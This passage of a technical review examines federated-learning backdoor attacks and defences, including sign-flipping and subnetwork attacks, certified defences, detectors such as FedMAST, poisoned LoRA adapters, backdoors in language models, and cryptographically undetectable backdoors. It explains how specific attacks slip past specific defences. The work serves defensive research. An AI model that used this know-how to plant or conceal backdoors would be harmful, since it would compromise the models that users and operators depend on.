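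The sign-flipping attack F3BA evaded SparseFed in an appendix test by Fang and Chen. The server accepted changes to 10,000 weights per round for the small CIFAR-10 network and 400,000 for ResNet-18. The ResNet-18 limit is about 3.6 per cent of the network's weights, much looser than the 0.8 per cent or less that Panda and colleagues used on CIFAR-10. F3BA flips at most about 110,000 of ResNet-18's weights, so all the flips could fit into a single round.

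The large flips that made the default version of F3BA fail against Bulyan help it against SparseFed, which favours large changes. SparseFed also does nothing about the optimised trigger, which contributed more than the flips in the tests against CRFL.

### Counting how many clients use a weight

In *Lockdown* (2023), each client trains only its own subset of the weights. The server counts how many clients share each weight, rather than measuring how much it changed, and discards weights that too few share. This prevents an attacker from placing a backdoor in weights that no other client uses.

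If ten clients train and the server keeps only the weights that at least four of them have in their subsets, a lone attacker needs three honest clients to have chosen the same weight. Making a larger change to that weight does not help the attacker, although it would under SparseFed. The attacker therefore has to use weights that many clients choose, where honest training is most likely to undo the backdoor.

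An attacker can imitate the subsets that honest clients choose, or have several malicious clients choose the same subset. With four malicious clients in the example, every weight they all choose would pass even if no honest client chose it. The server's threshold therefore has to exceed the number of malicious clients, which the server does not know.

A higher threshold also removes more of what honest clients have learned. If only two clients have pictures of a rare disease, the weights needed to recognise it may be missing from most other clients' subsets. The server cannot distinguish these weights from a backdoor's by counting clients, just as it cannot distinguish an honest user of a rare word from an attacker by taking the median.

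### Sending a ranking instead of an update

Federated Rank Learning (*FRL*; Mozaffari, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, 2021) prevents clients from changing any weights. The server gives every connection in the network a fixed random weight, and training consists of choosing which connections to keep. This can work because a large random network contains many smaller ones, some of which happen to perform the task well.

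Each client gives every connection a score, adjusts the scores using its own data, and sends the server a ranking of the connections from least to most useful. The server gives each connection points for its position in each client's ranking, adds up the points, and ranks the connections by their totals. The clients use this combined ranking in the next round, and the final network keeps the top half of the connections in each layer.

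A client cannot send an enormous value under this scheme, because every client gives out the same set of points and chooses only which connection gets each one. In a layer with four connections, the points are 0, 1, 2 and 3. In the example below, two honest clients agree that A and B are the best connections, and an attacker wants to replace B with C.

| Connection | Client 1 | Client 2 | Attacker | Total |
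|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 | 1 | 7 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Both honest clients preferred B to C, but the server keeps A and C because the attacker gave C the most points and B none. The attacker could not have got D into the network, because D could reach at most 3 points and B would still have at least 4. A client's influence is therefore limited, but it can decide whether a connection close to the cut-off is kept.

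Mozaffari and colleagues analyse a simpler vote, in which each client says only whether to keep a connection and the majority decides. If $n$ clients vote, a share $\alpha$ of them is malicious, and an honest client keeps a good connection with probability $p$, they bound the probability of losing that connection by

$$\frac{1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{n\,p\,(1-p)}{\bigl(n\,(p + \alpha(1-2p) - \tfrac12)\bigr)^2}}.$$

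With 25 clients, a fifth of them malicious, the bound is 12.5 per cent when $p$ is 0.9 and 82 per cent when $p$ is 0.6. The protection therefore depends on honest clients agreeing, as it does for the median. Mozaffari and colleagues argue that the bound also applies to the ranked vote because rankings contain more detailed information. The example above is evidence against this, because B lost the ranked vote but would have won a simple majority vote by two to one.

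The experiments used attacks meant to lower the model's accuracy, in which malicious clients reversed the ranking they had learned from honest data. The table shows clean accuracy on non-IID CIFAR-10, with 25 of 1,000 clients taking part in each round.

| Method | No attackers (%) | 10% malicious (%) | 20% malicious (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 85.4 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Trimmed mean | 84.9 | 56.3 | 20.5 |
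| Multi-Krum | 84.7 | 58.8 | 25.6 |
| Federated Rank Learning | 85.3 | 79.0 | 69.5 |

These are good results for a method that loses almost no accuracy when there is no attack, but they do not include an attack success rate for a backdoor. Someone planting a backdoor would change the positions of only a few connections in the ranking. The scheme does block some methods from earlier sections, because a client cannot flip a weight's sign or make it larger. However, if a random network contains a subnetwork that classifies pictures accurately, it may also contain one that does so and responds to a trigger.

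*Not All Edges are Equally Robust* (2025) develops Vulnerable Edge Manipulation, an attack on Federated Rank Learning. The attack identifies the connections in each layer that are easiest to affect and optimises the malicious rankings to do the most damage through them. The paper concludes that Federated Rank Learning is not inherently robust. The attack aims to damage the model, but targeting vulnerable connections would also suit a backdoor that needs only a few of them.

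### Keeping the classifier on the client

In *FL-PLAS* (2025), the server combines only the earlier layers of the network. Each client keeps its own final layers, which turn the network's internal features into class scores. The method is meant for systems with a high share of malicious clients, where a majority-based rule would favour the attackers.

An attacker's final layers never reach anyone else, however many clients the attacker controls. This would prevent the Subnet Replacement Attack in its usual form, because the attack's chain must connect to the target class in the last layer. It should also interfere with attacks on critical layers when the last layer is critical, as it was in ResNet-18.

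The attacker can still influence the shared layers. If the attacker trains these layers to produce the same internal features for pictures with the trigger as for ordinary pictures of birds, an honest client's unaltered classifier will label the triggered pictures as birds. This is a serious possibility, because poisoned convolutional layers were enough for the backdoor to work when Zhuang and colleagues ran Multi-Krum on each layer separately.

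Keeping the classifier private also means that the server no longer has a complete model to give to a new user, who needs labelled examples to train the missing layers. A client with few pictures of some class may train a classifier that recognises that class poorly. Clean accuracy measured with each client's own classifier is therefore not directly comparable with the accuracy of a single shared model.

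### Adapters send few numbers but change many weights

People who adapt large language models often limit the number of trainable values for practical reasons. In low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, they leave the original weight matrix $W$ unchanged and train two narrow matrices, $B$ and $A$, whose product is added to it:

$$W' = W + BA.$$

If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns and the adapter has rank 8, $B$ and $A$ together contain 65,536 numbers. That is 0.4 per cent of the 16.8 million weights in $W$. In federated training, clients can send these numbers instead of an update to the whole matrix.

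The product $BA$ can still change every weight in $W$. Altering one number in $B$ can change a whole row of 4,096 weights. The adapter does restrict the pattern of the changes, because every row of $BA$ is a combination of the same eight rows of $A$.

*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports that poisoned training data can reliably plant backdoors in LoRA adapters. The setting is an online repository where people download finished adapters, often after only a brief check. The result shows that LoRA's restricted pattern of weight changes can still contain a backdoor, though in federated learning the backdoor would also have to survive averaging with honest clients' adapters.

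*FedGraph* (2026) applies existing data-poisoning backdoors to federated fine-tuning of language models and proposes a defence that combines clients' updates using a graph. It calls the effect of backdoors in this setting underexplored. Successful tests of aggregation rules on image classifiers are therefore weak evidence that the rules would protect adapters, especially since the numbers that clients send relate only indirectly to the model's weights.

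Under a norm limit, two updates with the same norm can have very different effects on the model. For example, if $B$ and $A$ are single numbers, both equal to 1, raising $B$ by 0.1 increases their product from 1 to 1.1. If $B$ is 0.1 and $A$ is 10, the same increase in $B$ doubles the product from 1 to 2. A server could measure the change in $BA$ instead, but it would have to work with a much larger matrix.

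A simple way to combine adapters is to average their $A$ and $B$ matrices separately, but this can also introduce changes that neither client's adapter makes alone. Suppose one client sends $B = 2$ and $A = 0$, and another sends $B = 0$ and $A = 2$. Each client's product is 0, so neither adapter changes the model by itself, but the averages are $B = 1$ and $A = 1$, and their product is 1. Two malicious clients could in principle use this to divide a backdoor between adapters that each behave normally when the server tests them alone. Testing the combined adapter would avoid this problem, but the server would still have to find the backdoor without knowing its trigger.

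## Robust training, certificates and limits on detection

A server that cannot find a backdoor may still be able to make it harmless. It can add noise to the model, rely on honest clients to train the model against likely triggers, or train many models and combine their predictions by majority vote. Some of these methods come with a certificate, but none of the certificates defines its limit by the number of weights changed. Other proofs suggest that finding a backdoor is sometimes infeasible. They concern a defender who examines one finished model, whereas a federated server can also compare updates from many clients.

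### Noise in training and a vote afterwards

In *CRFL*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2021) describe their method as the first general framework for certifying federated learning against backdoors. In every round, the server averages the updates and clips the resulting model, shrinking all its weights in proportion if their norm exceeds a limit $\rho$. This clipping applies to the model itself, not to clients' updates as in earlier sections. The server then adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every weight and sends the noisy model to the clients. After the last round, it makes 1,000 copies of the clipped model and adds different noise to each. To classify an input, it runs all the copies and returns the class that most of them predict.

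If an attack has changed the model only slightly, the noise makes copies of the poisoned model hard to distinguish from noisy copies of the model that training would have produced without the attack. A class with a clear lead then wins the vote in both cases. If no class has a clear lead, the server returns no prediction.

### What the certificate limits

Suppose $R$ attackers each train once on poisoned data, all in the same round. Attacker $i$ has a share $p_i$ in the average, trains for $\tau_i$ steps at learning rate $\eta_i$, poisons a share $r_i$ of the examples in each step and multiplies the update by $\gamma_i$. Each poisoned example differs from the original by $\delta_i$. Apart from a small statistical error, the vote is certain to give the same result as it would without the attack if

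$$R\sum_{i=1}^{R}\bigl(p_i\,\gamma_i\,\tau_i\,\eta_i\,r_i\,\|\delta_i\|\bigr)^2 \;\le\; \frac{\kappa\,\sigma_a^2}{2L^2\prod_{t>a}\bigl(2\Phi(\rho_t/\sigma_t)-1\bigr)}.$$

Here $a$ is the round of the attack, $L$ limits how much a change in an example can change a training step, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The winner's lead enters through

$$\kappa = -\log\bigl(1-(\sqrt{p_A}-\sqrt{p_B})^2\bigr),$$

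where $p_A$ is a lower bound on the winning class's share of the vote and $p_B$ an upper bound on the runner-up's.

The certificate therefore limits the size of the change to each poisoned training example. It sets no fixed maximum on the number of attackers, but with $R$ identical attackers the permitted change is proportional to $1/R$. Xie and colleagues suggest that the proof could extend to attacks at regular intervals but do not state a theorem for that case.

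In the MNIST tests, one attacker among 20 clients poisoned five of the 100 examples in each step and multiplied its update by 10. With these settings, the formula permits a change of at most about 2 per example, well above the trigger's size of 0.1. If the attacker multiplied the update by 100, the permitted change would fall to about 0.2.

These figures offer limited reassurance. The value of $L$ in the calculation assumes that labels stay the same, but the attackers also changed the labels of the poisoned pictures. The proof requires a convex loss, which neural networks do not have, and all the tests used logistic regression, a single-layer model.

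In principle, honest training after the attack strengthens the guarantee, because each round shrinks the product in the denominator. In the MNIST tests, however, $\rho$ was more than 200 times $\sigma$, so each factor was almost exactly 1 and later rounds added practically nothing. Lowering the factor to 0.99 would require a $\sigma$ of about $\rho/2.6$. Noise of that size in all 7,840 weights of the MNIST model would have a norm about 34 times the limit on the model's own norm.

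### From training data to weights

Changing only a few weights does not satisfy the condition. An attacker who flips signs or overwrites a subnetwork edits the weights directly, so there is no $\delta$ to measure. But the last step of the proof also covers direct edits, since it depends only on the distance between two finished models, and it does not need a convex loss. If $e$ is the difference between the models, the vote stays the same as long as

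$$\|e\| \le \sigma\sqrt{2\kappa}.$$

The tests used 1,000 copies and an error allowance of 0.1 per cent, so $\kappa$ is at most about 0.75 even when all the copies agree. Noise of 0.01 then protects against changes with a norm of up to 0.012. This limit covers flipping the signs of 10,000 weights of size 0.00005, but not flipping the sign of a single weight of size 0.02.

In the earlier example with ten clients, 100 weights were each 0.005 higher after averaging, a change with a norm of 0.05. Covering that change would take noise of about 0.04 in every weight, twice the size of the 0.02 weight mentioned above.

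Fang and Chen tested CRFL on neural networks against F3BA, their sign-flipping attack. With noise of 0.001, F3BA succeeded nearly 100 per cent of the time. By the formula above, that much noise protects against changes of up to about 0.0012, but flipping the sign of one weight of size 0.001 changes it by 0.002. DBA and Neurotoxin failed on Tiny-ImageNet at the same noise level, but DBA also failed there under plain averaging.

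Fang and Chen then increased the noise until the certified limit was larger than the trigger in every round. This stopped F3BA in most rounds, but the model lost nearly half its clean accuracy compared with plain averaging. This suggests that enough noise to stop a strong attack may leave a model of little use. The result does not contradict the theorem, which does not cover neural networks or attackers who return round after round. Fang and Chen still recommend CRFL or Bulyan when clean accuracy is already good enough or matters less.

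### Training against likely triggers

Honest clients can also weaken a backdoor through their own training. In adversarial training, a model learns from inputs that someone has altered to mislead it. The usual form minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\;\max_{\|\epsilon\|\le r} \mathcal{L}(f(x+\epsilon),\,y),$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss and $\epsilon$ is the most harmful change of size up to $r$ to the input $x$, whose correct label is $y$. In a federated version, each honest client does this with its own data and sends an ordinary update to the server.

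Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2022), in *FLIP*, adapt the idea to backdoors by searching for patterns that could act as triggers. An honest client takes the global model $f$ it has received and looks for a pattern $d$ and a mask $m$ (which sets where the pattern covers the picture) that minimise

$$\mathcal{L}\bigl(f((1-m)\odot x + m\odot d),\,y_t\bigr) + \alpha\,\|m\|_1.$$

The first term is small when the model assigns the altered pictures to a target class $y_t$, and the second favours small patterns. The client adds the pattern to its own pictures, keeps their correct labels and trains on them alongside the originals. The finished model can also reject inputs on which its confidence is low. The confidence threshold was 30 per cent for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and 40 per cent for CIFAR-10.

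FLIP does not depend on how many weights the attacker changes, and it should work with secure aggregation because the server does not inspect individual updates. However, honest clients need suitable data. A client with five or fewer images of a class cannot train the model to resist triggers that make it mistake that class for another.

The main tests used 100 clients with non-IID data. Ten took part in each round, four of them malicious, and the attacks began after the model had converged. When each attacker took part only once, FLIP reduced the attack success rate on CIFAR-10 from 80.5 to 7.8 per cent, but seven of the nine existing defences in the comparison did better. The table shows the results when attackers took part in every round.

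| Defence | MNIST: clean accuracy / attack success (%) | Fashion-MNIST: clean accuracy / attack success (%) | CIFAR-10: clean accuracy / attack success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.7 / 100.0 | 80.4 / 100.0 | 77.8 / 84.7 |
| Krum | 97.6 / 0.1 | 73.2 / 20.0 | 40.3 / 18.8 |
| Median | 98.1 / 66.0 | 84.1 / 99.3 | 57.0 / 70.0 |
| FLTrust | 92.0 / 20.6 | 74.6 / 35.4 | 74.9 / 68.7 |
| FLIP | 96.6 / 1.9 | 73.0 / 17.7 | 71.3 / 22.9 |

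Zhang and colleagues write that all existing defences failed against the repeated attack, but Krum did slightly better than FLIP on MNIST and about as well on Fashion-MNIST. FLIP's clear advantage was on CIFAR-10, where Krum lowered accuracy far more. The comparison with Bulyan is weak evidence of how well that rule works, because with ten clients it can tolerate only one attacker. FLIP also lowered clean accuracy, by two to seven percentage points.

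The accompanying proof covers logistic regression with one honest and one malicious client. It gives a lower bound on how much the defence raises the loss on triggered pictures. For each picture, the bound is the smallest change in any class's score minus the change in the target class's score. The target is one of the classes, so this difference is never positive. At best, the theorem shows that the loss does not fall, which does not guarantee a lower attack success rate.

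The theorem also requires the client's pattern to be close enough to the real trigger, and nobody can check this without knowing the trigger. The experiment in the same simple setting is more encouraging, because the success rate under repeated attack fell from 63.8 to 4.9 per cent. Zhang and colleagues report that FLIP also withstood most attacks designed with knowledge of it, but they tested only fixed-patch triggers.

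Some attacks that change only a few weights could defeat FLIP's search for trigger patterns. Neural Cleanse, which uses the same kind of search, missed the trigger in an attack that replaced a subnetwork, and a FLIP client that made the same mistake would train the model against the wrong pattern. F3BA's trigger, a small square, is closer to those FLIP was built for, but the attackers keep adjusting it, so honest clients would have to keep finding new patterns during training.

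### A vote among many models

A server can also certify predictions without adding noise. In *Provably Secure Federated Learning against Malicious Clients*, Cao, Jia and Gong (2021) train many global models, each on a random subset of $k$ of the $n$ clients, and return the class that most models predict. A malicious client may tamper with its data and updates in any way, but it can influence only the models it helps to train.

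If $m$ clients are malicious, the share of subsets with at least one of them is

$$q = 1 - \binom{n-m}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

In the worst case, the attackers switch all these models from the leading class to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by $2q$. A prediction is therefore safe if the gap without the attack would exceed $2q$.

With 100 clients and subsets of ten, one attacker can influence 10 per cent of the models, so the top class must lead by more than 20 percentage points. The required lead rises to 38 points with two attackers and 83 with five, and with seven no lead is large enough.

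This certificate holds whether a malicious client changes one weight or all of them, because it depends only on the number of malicious clients. It also offers some protection for stored models, because flipping a bit in one of 500 models can change only one vote.

This method requires a lot of computation. There are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten clients from 100, so in practice the server trains models on only a sample of these groups. Xie and colleagues put the number of models in the hundreds, as do Fang and Chen, who left the method out of their tests for this reason. Training 500 models with ten clients each takes 50 times as much computation as training one model with all 100 clients for the same number of rounds.

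As in *Lockdown*, knowledge that only a few honest clients have can also be lost. If only two of the 100 clients have it, about 81 per cent of the models never learn it. Larger subsets would spread this knowledge to more models, but they would also spread an attacker's influence just as widely.

### When adversarial examples imply backdoors

Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020), in *Attack of the Tails*, argue that backdoors are hard to rule out because neural networks have adversarial examples, inputs that a slight change causes them to misclassify. Their proof turns a change to the input into a change to one layer's weights. Suppose the attacker wants the model to misclassify $k$ chosen inputs and leave its output on a set of ordinary inputs unchanged. Let $W$ be the layer's weights and $a_j$ the values that reach the layer for input $j$. If an adversarial change to a chosen input would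 alter those values by $e_j$, the attacker needs a change $\Delta$ to the weights such that

$$\Delta a_j = 0 \ \text{ for ordinary inputs}, \qquad \Delta a_j = W e_j \ \text{ for chosen inputs}.$$

For a chosen input, the edited layer then produces what the original layer would have produced for the adversarial version, and the rest of the network makes the same mistake. The equations have a solution if the vectors $a_j$ are linearly independent, meaning that none is a combination of the others. If the adversarial changes have size at most $\epsilon$, there is a solution with

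$$\|\Delta\| \le \frac{\epsilon\sqrt{k}}{s},$$

where $s$ is the smallest singular value of the matrix made up of the vectors $a_j$. It is small when some of these vectors are nearly combinations of others.

The change has a norm of at most 0.5 when $\epsilon = 0.1$, $s = 1$ and there are 25 chosen inputs. Lowering $s$ to 0.01 raises the limit to 50, which is not a small change. The theorem also assumes a fully connected network in which no layer can enlarge its input.

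Linear independence is a demanding condition, although Wang and colleagues describe the theorem's conditions as mild. At a layer that receives 512 values, at most 512 inputs can be linearly independent, counting ordinary and chosen ones together, while CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training pictures. The theorem does not cover the model's output on inputs outside the set.

The resulting backdoor changes only one layer and can have a low norm, but it may change many weights, because the solution with the smallest norm will usually alter most of the weights in that layer. The theorem also proves only that a suitable edit exists. A malicious client would still have to get that edit through averaging or a robust aggregation rule.

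### Checking one model in the worst case

Wang and colleagues also prove that detecting a backdoor is NP-hard, so no efficient method can succeed on every possible model unless P = NP, which most computer scientists believe is false. In their proof, the defender has a neural network $f$ and a function $g$ that gives the correct output for every input, and must decide whether their outputs ever differ.

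The proof starts from 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a logical formula. Wang and colleagues turn any such formula into a network that differs from $g$ on some input exactly when the formula has a solution. An efficient detector that worked on all networks would therefore solve 3-SAT efficiently.

This result concerns the worst case, so the backdoors that attackers actually plant may still be easy to find, just as many individual 3-SAT formulas are easy to solve. The defender in the proof knows the correct answer to every input, which no server does, but has no training history and no other model for comparison.

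A second result concerns detectors that follow gradients, repeatedly adjusting an input in the direction that most changes the output. Wang and colleagues construct a network whose output differs from the correct one only in a tiny region and is flat elsewhere, so a search from a random starting point has no direction to follow. Their proof sketch places the backdoor where the average of the inputs is at least one half, but this region is not tiny, since it contains half of all uniformly random inputs. The argument works with a higher threshold, such as three quarters, where the share of inputs above it is at most $e^{-n/8}$ for $n$ input values, or about $e^{-384}$ for a CIFAR-10 picture. However, this network is so simple that anyone who read its weights could work out where the backdoor is.

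### Backdoors protected by cryptography

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) considers a company that trains a model for a customer, such as a bank that wants to automate loan decisions. The company keeps a secret key, which it can use to change any application slightly so that the model approves it. Goldwasser and colleagues call a backdoor undetectable if no efficient program can distinguish the model from an honestly trained one.

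Their first construction can add a backdoor to any model. It uses digital signatures, codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The altered model changes its output when the input carries a valid signature. As long as nobody can forge signatures, someone who can only submit inputs will not find one on which the altered model differs from the original. This guarantee does not cover a defender who can read the weights, as a federated server can. The backdoor also survives further training by gradient descent.

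The second construction is undetectable even to someone who has the weights and the training data. It applies to models with random features, in which the first layer's weights are random and training adjusts only the output layer. The company follows the agreed procedure on the customer's data, but draws the random weights from a distribution with a hidden pattern. One version of the proof assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve, and another assumes that it is hard to find a sparse pattern in noisy data.

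The proof assumes the company has control that a malicious client lacks. The server normally chooses the initial weights, and the client can only send an update, which the server combines with others. The construction better fits an outside supplier that provides the starting model. It also does not rely on changing only a few weights, since the hidden pattern affects the distribution of the whole first layer.

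Goldwasser and colleagues recommend research on ways to neutralise backdoors without detecting them. Among other methods, they propose adding noise to each input before classifying it. The defender must then know how large a change activates the backdoor, and an attacker who knows the noise in advance can prepare for it.

They also suggest making the trainer prove that it followed the agreed training procedure, using random numbers it did not choose. If federated learning clients had to provide such a proof, they could not flip signs or overwrite neurons, because neither is part of ordinary training, but they could still follow the procedure on mislabelled data.

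Backdoors planted with mislabelled data may be harder to hide. Goldwasser and colleagues think that poisoning the data would probably not produce an undetectable backdoor, because existing tests find traces of it. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) proves a related result about identifying the trigger. If an attacker can install a trigger rule using $m$ examples labelled according to that rule, a defender with $m$ such examples can run the same training and obtain a model that recognises the trigger equally well. An attacker therefore cannot use this method to install a rule that the defender could not learn from the same number of examples.

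Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Both the attacker and the defender succeeded when the trigger depended on one secret position in the input, but they did no better than chance when it depended on a hard cryptographic problem.

The theorem does not cover attackers who edit weights directly, so it gives no guarantee against sign flips or replaced subnetworks. It also assumes that the defender has examples labelled by whether they contain the trigger. A federated server usually has no such examples, so it usually cannot use the method, even against a backdoor that came entirely from poisoned labels.

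### One finished model or many updates

In the hardness and undetectability proofs, the defender examines a single model. A federated server that can see individual updates can also use the weights from which all the clients started, and can compare their updates with one another and with those from earlier rounds. Proving that such a server must fail would require showing that the whole set of updates looks the same with an attacker as without one, and that the backdoor survives aggregation. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Goldwasser and colleagues prove this.

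Such a proof might be possible under some assumptions about honest clients. A client that mislabels pictures by accident can send exactly the same update as one that does so on purpose, and no comparison can then distinguish the two. But honest training is unlikely to produce an update with thousands of flipped signs.

Comparing updates worked in some of Wang and colleagues' own experiments. The attackers tried to make a CIFAR-10 model classify one airline's aeroplanes as trucks. Krum and Multi-Krum stopped attackers who only trained on mislabelled pictures, because the resulting updates were unusually large. Attackers who kept their updates close to the global model got past both rules.

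In a further test, ten honest clients also had pictures of that airline's planes, with the correct labels. Krum never selected any of their updates. Multi-Krum occasionally did, but only when several of them took part in the same round.

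## Detectors that combine several kinds of evidence

Wang and colleagues' attack got past Krum by keeping its updates close to the global model, because Krum measures only distance. A server can make malicious updates harder to disguise by measuring each update in many ways, in the hope that hiding one sign of tampering will make another more visible. FedMAST, a recent detector built on this idea, rejected at least 92 per cent of the malicious updates in each of six attacks, but it also rejected between 4 and 24 per cent of the honest ones.

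### Why hiding one sign may expose another

Krauß and Dmitrienko (2023) made an early version of this argument in *Avoid Adversarial Adaption in Federated Learning by Multi-Metric Investigations*, which presents a detector called MESAS. It takes six measurements of each client's model: its distance from the global model, the angle between the two, the number of weights that increased, the variance, and the largest and smallest changes to any weight. An attacker who shrinks an update to pass the distance check also changes the angle, and correcting the angle may produce an unusual number of increased weights. That count is hard to optimise against because training follows gradients, and a tiny change to a weight usually doesn't change the count.

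MESAS also measures each layer separately. In one test, nine of the 20 clients were attackers, and they kept their last layers benign to evade FoolsGold, a defence that compares clients' last layers. The backdoor worked 63.5 per cent of the time under FoolsGold and 2.0 per cent under MESAS.

The argument that hiding one sign of an attack exposes another does not always hold when the attacker changes only a few weights. In the earlier example with a million weights, the attacker raised 100 of them by 0.05. The largest change in an honest update would be about 0.005 if its entries were normally distributed, so the maximum would expose the attacker. Suppose the attacker instead raises 1,000 weights by 0.005 each, with the same total effect on the network. The largest change no longer stands out, the norm rises by only about 1 per cent, and the number of increased weights grows by about 500,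 which is no more than the ordinary variation between clients.

### The 22 features

In the preprint *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces*, Subramanian, Khan and Islam (2026) present FedMAST, which uses many more measurements. They argue that when an attacker suppresses one signal but keeps the backdoor effective, the evidence can shift to another signal. The server computes 22 features of each update, in five groups. The "head" is the network's final layer, which produces the class scores, and the "backbone" is everything before it.

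| Group | Features |
|---|---|
| Size and position | Norm; distance from the round's average update; distance from past updates; cosine with the round's average |
| Direction | Cosine with the average of the other clients; cosine with past updates; similarity of the layers' relative norms; agreement with past signs in the head |
| Share of the change in each layer | Norm of the head; norm of the last backbone stage; head's share of the total; ratio of head to backbone; head's share multiplied by backbone kurtosis |
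| Shape of the change | Two measures of the head's singular values; skewness of one stage; kurtosis of another; highest kurtosis in the backbone |
| Consistency across layers | Cosines for the head and the last stage separately; evenness of the changes across classes; largest entry of the last stage relative to its norm |

Kurtosis is the most useful of these for finding a large change to few weights. For entries $x$ with mean $\mu$ and variance $v$, excess kurtosis is

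$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[(x-\mu)^4]}{v^2} - 3,$$

which is zero for a normal distribution and grows quickly when a few entries are much larger than the rest. Raising 100 weights by 0.05 in the example lengthens the update by 12 per cent but raises its excess kurtosis from 0 to about 400. Real honest updates are less regular, so the contrast would be smaller. Flipping 10,000 weights of size 0.0005 would raise it by only about 0.01, so a change to very small weights could still pass.

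The features have different units, so the server expresses each as a distance from the round's median:

$$z_{i,k} = \frac{x_{i,k} - \operatorname{med}_j x_{j,k}}{1.4826\,\operatorname{MAD}_j x_{j,k}}.$$

MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the typical distance of clients' values from their median. If the median norm is 1 and the MAD is 0.05, the attacker's norm of 1.12 gives $z = 1.6$, which is hardly unusual. FedMAST averages the two largest values of $|z|$ in each group and uses the highest of the five averages as the client's score for the round.

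### Paired features and past updates

A second score uses four pairs of features, which Subramanian and colleagues call squeeze pairs. One pair combines distance from past updates with the norm of the last backbone stage, to expose an attacker who makes a small change overall but concentrates it in late layers. The other pairs combine direction with the head's singular values, the head's share of the change with their concentration, and the head-to-backbone ratio with kurtosis. The score is the largest value of

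$$\sqrt{z_a^2 + z_b^2}$$

over the four pairs. Two moderately unusual values of 2.5 therefore give 3.5, more than a single value of 3 would.

Subramanian and colleagues describe this as a test of whether the paired features are coherent, but the formula doesn't account for how they relate. Values of 2.5 and 2.5 score the same as 2.5 and −2.5, even if honest updates always move both features in the same direction. All eight features also contribute to the round score, so some of the evidence counts twice.

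The choice of pairs has only modest support. Subramanian and colleagues ranked all 231 possible pairs by how well each separated malicious from honest updates. In four of six attacks, the best of the four pairs they chose ranked above the 90th percentile. If the attacks are independent, four pairs picked at random would do at least that well about one time in nine.

The third score compares a client's $z$ values with those of previously accepted updates, which the server pools across clients. The server also compares the raw features with this pool, which gives it a reference point when many clients in a round are malicious.

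FedMAST keeps a record for each client, including trends in five of the features and how suspicious the client's past updates were. These trends affect the order in which the server drops or readmits updates, but they cannot cause a rejection by themselves, whereas the record of singular values can.

### Following singular values over rounds

A layer's update is a matrix, and its singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$ measure how strongly it acts along each of a set of perpendicular directions. FedMAST computes the largest value's share of the total and the entropy of all the shares:

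$$R = \frac{\sigma_1}{\sum_j \sigma_j}, \qquad H = -\sum_j p_j \log p_j, \quad p_j = \frac{\sigma_j}{\sum_k \sigma_k}.$$

If a matrix has four singular values and only one is above zero, $R$ is 1 and $H$ is 0. If all four are equal, $R$ is 0.25 and $H$ is 1.39. The server computes both for three stages of the backbone, converts them to $z$ values and subtracts the average for $R$ from the average for $H$. The result, $s$, is positive when the client's change is spread over more directions than other clients' changes. Each time the client takes part, the server updates a running score:

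$$D \leftarrow 0.7\,D + 0.3\,s.$$

Averaging makes a weak but persistent difference easier to detect. If an honest client's $s$ varies independently around zero with a standard deviation of 1, the standard deviation of its running score eventually falls to about 0.42, while a steady difference of 1 keeps its full size.

The server rejects an update if the client has taken part at least five times and its score is above both 0.5 and the 85th percentile for clients with enough history. At most 15 per cent of those clients can exceed that percentile, so the rule cannot catch all of an attacker's clients if the attacker controls a larger share. If the 85th percentile is above 0.5, the rule also flags clients when nobody is attacking.

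The test treats only a higher $s$ as suspicious, and changing a few weights may lower it. Suppose the million weights form a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix. Random honest entries of about 0.001 give a largest singular value of about 0.06. If all 100 altered weights are in one row, the change adds a singular value of 0.5. The update becomes more concentrated, which lowers $s$ and makes the client look less suspicious. If the 100 weights are in different rows and columns, the singular values of the change are only 0.05 each and barely stand out. In both cases FedMAST would have to rely on kurtosis or its other structural features.

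### Results against six attacks

Subramanian and colleagues divided CIFAR-10 unevenly among 100 clients (Dirichlet parameter 0.9), ten of which took part in each of 200 rounds. Their network had 0.27 million weights, about a fortieth as many as ResNet-18. The server began with statistics from 50 earlier rounds without an attack.

The attacks included critical-layer poisoning, Neurotoxin, Yang and colleagues' gradient alignment attack, and 3DFed, which adds noise to malicious updates and sends decoys to mislead the server. The table gives average success rates over the last 100 rounds, while the shares of accepted and rejected updates cover the whole run.

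| Attack (attackers per round) | Success under other defences (%) | Success under FedMAST (%) | Malicious updates accepted (%) | Honest updates rejected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constrain-and-scale (1) | Trimmed mean: 85.7 | 2.6 | 3.5 | 16.3 |
| Neurotoxin (1) | Trimmed mean: 94.4 | 1.1 | 0 | 10.4 |
| Critical layers (1) | Multi-Krum: 100.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 15.4 |
| Gradient alignment (3) | AlignIns: 100.0; FLAME: 94.7 | 1.6 | 7.7 | 23.8 |
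| DBA (4) | AlignIns: 90.2; FLAME: 89.5 | 0.9 | 0 | 4.2 |
| 3DFed (3) | AlignIns: 99.0; FLAME: 85.3 | 1.2 | 0 | 9.8 |

These success rates are very low, but each attack was tested against only one or two other defences. The comparison for the attack on critical layers omits FedSurrogate, which held that attack's success rate to 1.1 per cent in tests by Abacha and colleagues. None of the six attacks flips signs or replaces a subnetwork.

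As well as detecting attacks, the server protected the model by taking the coordinate-wise median of the accepted updates, instead of their average, when it marked a round as suspicious. It did so in 56.5 per cent of the rounds with critical-layer attackers and 98.3 per cent of those with gradient alignment. The trimmed mean works much like the median and failed against Neurotoxin, so detection probably provided most of the protection against that attack. The median's contribution against gradient alignment is harder to judge, because Subramanian and colleagues did not test the median alone.

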